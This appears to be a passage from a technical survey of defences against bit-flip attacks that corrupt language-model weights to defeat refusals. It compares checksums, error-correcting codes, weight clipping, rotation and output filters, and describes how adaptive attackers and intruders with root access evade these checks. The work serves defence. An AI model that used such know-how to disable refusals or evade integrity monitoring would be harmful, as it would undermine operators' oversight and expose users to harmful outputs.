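Regular hashing needn't take much processor time. If a CPU takes a minute to hash an 8-billion-weight model, an hourly check keeps it busy for less than 2% of the time, and the GPU only has to send the CPU a copy of the weights. If the GPU does the hashing itself, it must read every weight. Reading the model's 16 gigabytes takes 16 milliseconds at one terabyte per second, the memory speed that Spoczynski and Melara give for GPUs. The hash calculation adds to this, but a check every few minutes could still take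 up little of the GPU's time.

Checking the weights at every step can slow text generation considerably, because producing a single token requires reading nearly all the weights once, as does a check. *RADAR* (2021), a defence for image classifiers, divides the weights into groups, stores a 2-bit checksum for each and recomputes the checksums whenever the model runs. On ResNet-18, a small image classifier, it caught more than 95% of flips and added less than 2% to the running time in a simulation. Liu and Chen applied the same method to four language models on an NVIDIA H200. Processing a 2,048-token prompt took 2–5% longer, because the model does so much arithmetic per weight at that stage that the checksums add little time. Generating one token took up to 131% longer. Liu and Chen caution that their software differs from the system in the original simulation.

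Such short checksums are also easy to defeat because two errors can cancel out. In Liu and Chen's tests, changing two bits could ruin a model without altering any checksum.

Another problem with *RADAR* is that when it detects an error, it suppresses the whole group of weights instead of restoring them. Liu and Chen flipped random bits at a rate of 3 in 10,000, which put an average of 1.2 flips in each group of 512 weights and at least one flip in about 70% of the groups. All four models they tested collapsed in every one of 1,000 trials with *RADAR* on, compared with 0.1% to 3.4% of trials without it.

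Other defences designed for image classifiers are also hard to carry over to language models. Aegis adds extra classifiers inside a network so that inference can stop before an error spreads. Coalson and colleagues note that this requires retraining, which takes a lot of computation for a large language model, and that adapting it to transformers takes considerable work. They object that methods for detecting corrupted weights, such as NeuroPots, either check the whole model, which also takes a lot of computation, or monitor only the weights that matter most for classification, which may not be the ones that refusals depend on.

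*LM-Fix* uses a language model's own output as a checksum for its weights. The operator runs a fixed test text through the intact model and stores the last layer's output. The software later runs the same text again and checks for an exact match, because a changed weight will usually change at least some of the output. With a 200-token test text, this check caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of random single-bit flips across ten models. Running it after every reply made the models 1.0% to 7.7% slower, with replies of up to 200 tokens.

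A longer test text catches more flips and takes more time, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B illustrate:

| Length of test text, in tokens | Single flips caught | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 17.0% |

Most of the flips the check missed were in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The check caught all the sets of 5 to 25 flips that Tahmasivand and colleagues took from *PRISONBREAK* and from Zahran and colleagues' attack on an FP8 version of Llama-3.2-3B. Tahmasivand's team didn't test the check against an attacker who knew the test text and tried to avoid detection, so an operator would do well to keep the text secret.

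The check can run after the model has written a reply but before the user receives it, so users needn't see a corrupted model's output. But it depends on the intact model always producing exactly the same numbers, and changing which requests a server processes together can alter them, as it did in Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiment. The operator must therefore run the check under the same conditions each time or accept false alarms. Hashing the memory avoids this problem but can't detect faults in the calculations, which *LM-Fix* sometimes can.

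Weight checks also don't cover the KV cache, which stores intermediate results. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each cache block when the server completes it and checking the hash before reuse. It argues that a fast, non-cryptographic hash is enough because bit flips change so few bits. That is reasonable for accidental flips, but a cryptographic hash or one with a secret key would be safer against an attacker who can calculate the hash in advance.

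### Restoring the weights

The simplest repair is to reload the model from a copy whose signature the operator has checked. Reloading replaces every weight, so it also removes undetected errors, and reloading on a regular schedule limits how long they can last. It doesn't remove the cause, so an attacker on the same GPU can corrupt the weights again, and a worn memory cell can fail again.

Tahmasivand and colleagues also devised a faster repair. Their software finds the damaged layer, then the rows and columns that contain wrong weights, and calculates the original values from stored reference results. Suppose a row of weights should give 10 for a certain input, the intact weights contribute 7, and the damaged weight multiplies an input of 3. The damaged weight's original value must then be 1. With enough stored results, the software can solve for up to 50 wrong weights per layer. The method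 takes 1.9% to 5% more memory and was over 100 times faster than reloading the model. The speed matters most for small devices that would otherwise have to download the model again.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides an error-correcting code in the weights of INT8 models. In its language-model tests, each block holds the top four bits of 12 weights, and 88 check bits let the software correct up to 12 wrong bits in it. The check bits replace the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no more memory. A secret key determines how to read the check bits. In the tests against attacks, the key also determines which weights share a block, which makes it hard for an attacker to put too many errors in one block.

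This worked well against two attacks on general ability. One used 160 bit flips to lower the MMLU score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70% to 37%, and correction brought it back to 70%. The other flipped more than a million sign bits in the same model, and correction restored the original weights exactly. The team didn't test refusals, but restoring every changed weight would also restore the model's original refusal behavior.

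However, the code can protect only roughly 40% of a model's weights, because each carrier weight holds five check bits and 12 protected weights need about 18 carriers. Rahaman and colleagues protect the layers that most affect ordinary performance, but flips that defeat refusals might fall in other layers. The team also assumes that errors hit the protected layers and leave the carriers intact.

According to the abstract, accuracy stays within about one point of normal with up to 12% of bits flipped. This is true of several of the image models but not the language models. With 6% of bits flipped, MMLU scores fell from 68.5% to 57.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 77.9% to 51.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rahaman and colleagues attribute at least part of these drops to the need to store some check bits in the damaged layers in these tests. Few deployed chips would have so many errors, so the results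 against attacks are more relevant here.

### Limiting the damage during computation

Some defences leave the wrong weight in memory and try to reduce its effect. Activation clamping limits activations, the values that pass between layers. The operator records their range on ordinary text, and the software then sets any value outside that range to the nearest limit. Coalson and colleagues tested a version called Ranger on three models with flipped bits, and the average attack success rate (ASR) was 87.2% both with and without it. They suggest that language models naturally produce some very large activations, which make the permitted range so wide that even the effects of large weight changes fit inside it.

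Weight clipping applies the same idea to the weights. Before each answer, the software limits every weight to its layer's original range. If the largest weight in a layer was 0.5 and a flip has changed another from 0.005 to 1.28, clipping reduces the changed weight to 0.5, which is still wrong, but by much less. In the same three models, clipping cut the average ASR from 87.2% to 9.6%, close to the intact models' 9.4%.

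Liu and Chen's method, Rotated Robustness, deals with the large inputs that magnify weight errors. A layer normally multiplies its inputs X by its weights W. The method uses a rotation Q, a transformation that mixes numbers without changing their overall length, and relies on the identity

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where Qᵀ reverses the rotation. The operator calculates QᵀW once and stores it in place of W, and the software rotates the inputs each time the model runs. Take two inputs, 6 and 0, with weights w₁ and w₂. The rotation turns the inputs into 4.24 and 4.24, and the weights into (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2. The result is still 6w₁, but no single weight now multiplies an input of 6.

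With 4,096 inputs, the effect can be much larger. If one input is 6 and the others are about 0.1, full mixing makes them all about 0.14. An error of 1.275 in one weight then changes an output by about 0.18, when it could have changed the output by 7.65 without mixing. To save time, the method mixes the largest inputs most thoroughly and the others less.

Liu and Chen flipped random bits in four INT8 models, with 1,000 trials for each. The undefended Qwen2.5-7B collapsed (perplexity above 100) in 3.4% of trials, while none of the models protected by rotation did. They then searched for the most damaging flips in eight models and repeated the search on each protected version. Every unprotected model collapsed after 2 to 18 flips, while six of the eight protected models survived 100 flips and the other two lasted for 79 and 99. On the H200, the method made reading a prompt 5.2% to 14.1% slower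 and writing a token 0.5% to 9.8% slower.

A rotation designed to improve quantisation did about as well on the five larger models, so operators who use such a rotation may already have some of this protection.

These tests measured perplexity and accuracy, so it is unknown whether rotation protects refusals. The search for damaging flips was also limited to an attacker who could see the rotated weights but didn't know how the defence was set up. In a separate test, Liu and Chen assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, and tried to recreate three known single-bit faults in the rotated models. This required changing between 1,906 and 12,197 bits, but they point out that other attacks might need fewer.

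Rotation also depends on INT8 to keep weight errors small. If an FP16 weight becomes −7,168, even an input of 0.14 changes the output by about 1,000. The method does not protect the scales of a quantised model either.

### Screening the answers

SafeDecoding changes how the software picks each token. A developer fine-tunes a more cautious copy of the model and uses it to make safer tokens more likely. Coalson and colleagues tested this on three models with flipped bits, and the average ASR fell from 88.9% to 41.5%. The results ranged from 11.3% for Llama-3-8B to 73.0% for Llama-2-7B, and they attribute this variation to differences in how robust the cautious copies were.

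Intention Analysis prompts the model to consider what the user is trying to achieve before it answers. On the same three models, it reduced the average ASR to 7.8%, and to zero for Llama-2-7B. The corrupted model performs this analysis itself, but Coalson and colleagues explain that the added prompt changes the model's outputs so much that bit flips chosen without it no longer work.

A separate filter has its own weights, so bit flips in the main model don't damage it. Coalson and colleagues didn't test one on their corrupted models, but they say defences that use separate models are effective and require a lot of computation. Gao's measurements of automated judges allow a rough estimate of a filter's effect. A filter that caught harmful replies as reliably as Gao's dedicated classifier would cut the average ASR in *PRISONBREAK* from 89.6% to about 2%. Using the general-purpose language models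 Gao tested as filters would leave it between 31% and 84%.

If the filter's weights are on the same GPU as the model's, an attacker could try to corrupt both. Putting the filter on a GPU that no other customer can use would make this much harder.

### Attackers who plan around the defence

Coalson and colleagues also tested three of these defences against an adaptive attacker. The table gives average ASRs, each over three models:

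| Defence | No defence | Defence, original flips | Defence, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clamping | 87.2% | 87.2% | not tested |
| Weight clipping | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 88.9% | 41.5% | 86.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 88.9% | 7.8% | 88.7% |

The adaptive figures are for an attacker who knows every detail of the operator's defence, such as the permitted range of the weights, the cautious copy of the model or the exact wording of the prompt. This attacker can also prepare on a copy of the whole system and then flip any bit in memory. Real hardware would allow fewer flips, and an operator may be able to keep some of these details secret. The results without adaptation are a better guide to attacks by someone who doesn't expect the defence.

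Only weight clipping still had much effect against the adaptive attacker, and even with it most harmful requests succeeded. Coalson and colleagues tested each defence alone, so a combination might do better. They also reported only ASRs for these tests, not how much the defences, or the flips chosen to get around them, reduced general ability.

None of these tests included an exact integrity check. Clipping, SafeDecoding and Intention Analysis work against flips that have particular effects, so an attacker can look for flips with other effects. A cryptographic hash of the weights in memory changes whenever any bit changes, regardless of how the change affects the model. The check is complete only if the hash covers everything the model loads, including the scales of quantised weights.

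An attacker would then have to do the damage between two checks or interfere with the checks. Another customer on the same GPU couldn't normally alter the checking program or the stored digest, but an intruder with root access could. Keeping the digest on another machine protects it, but not the program that reads the weights. The high overhead that Coalson and colleagues mention for checking a whole model applies mainly to checks at every step. An operator can reduce it by checking every few minutes, but a corrupted model may then answer users for longer before the next check.
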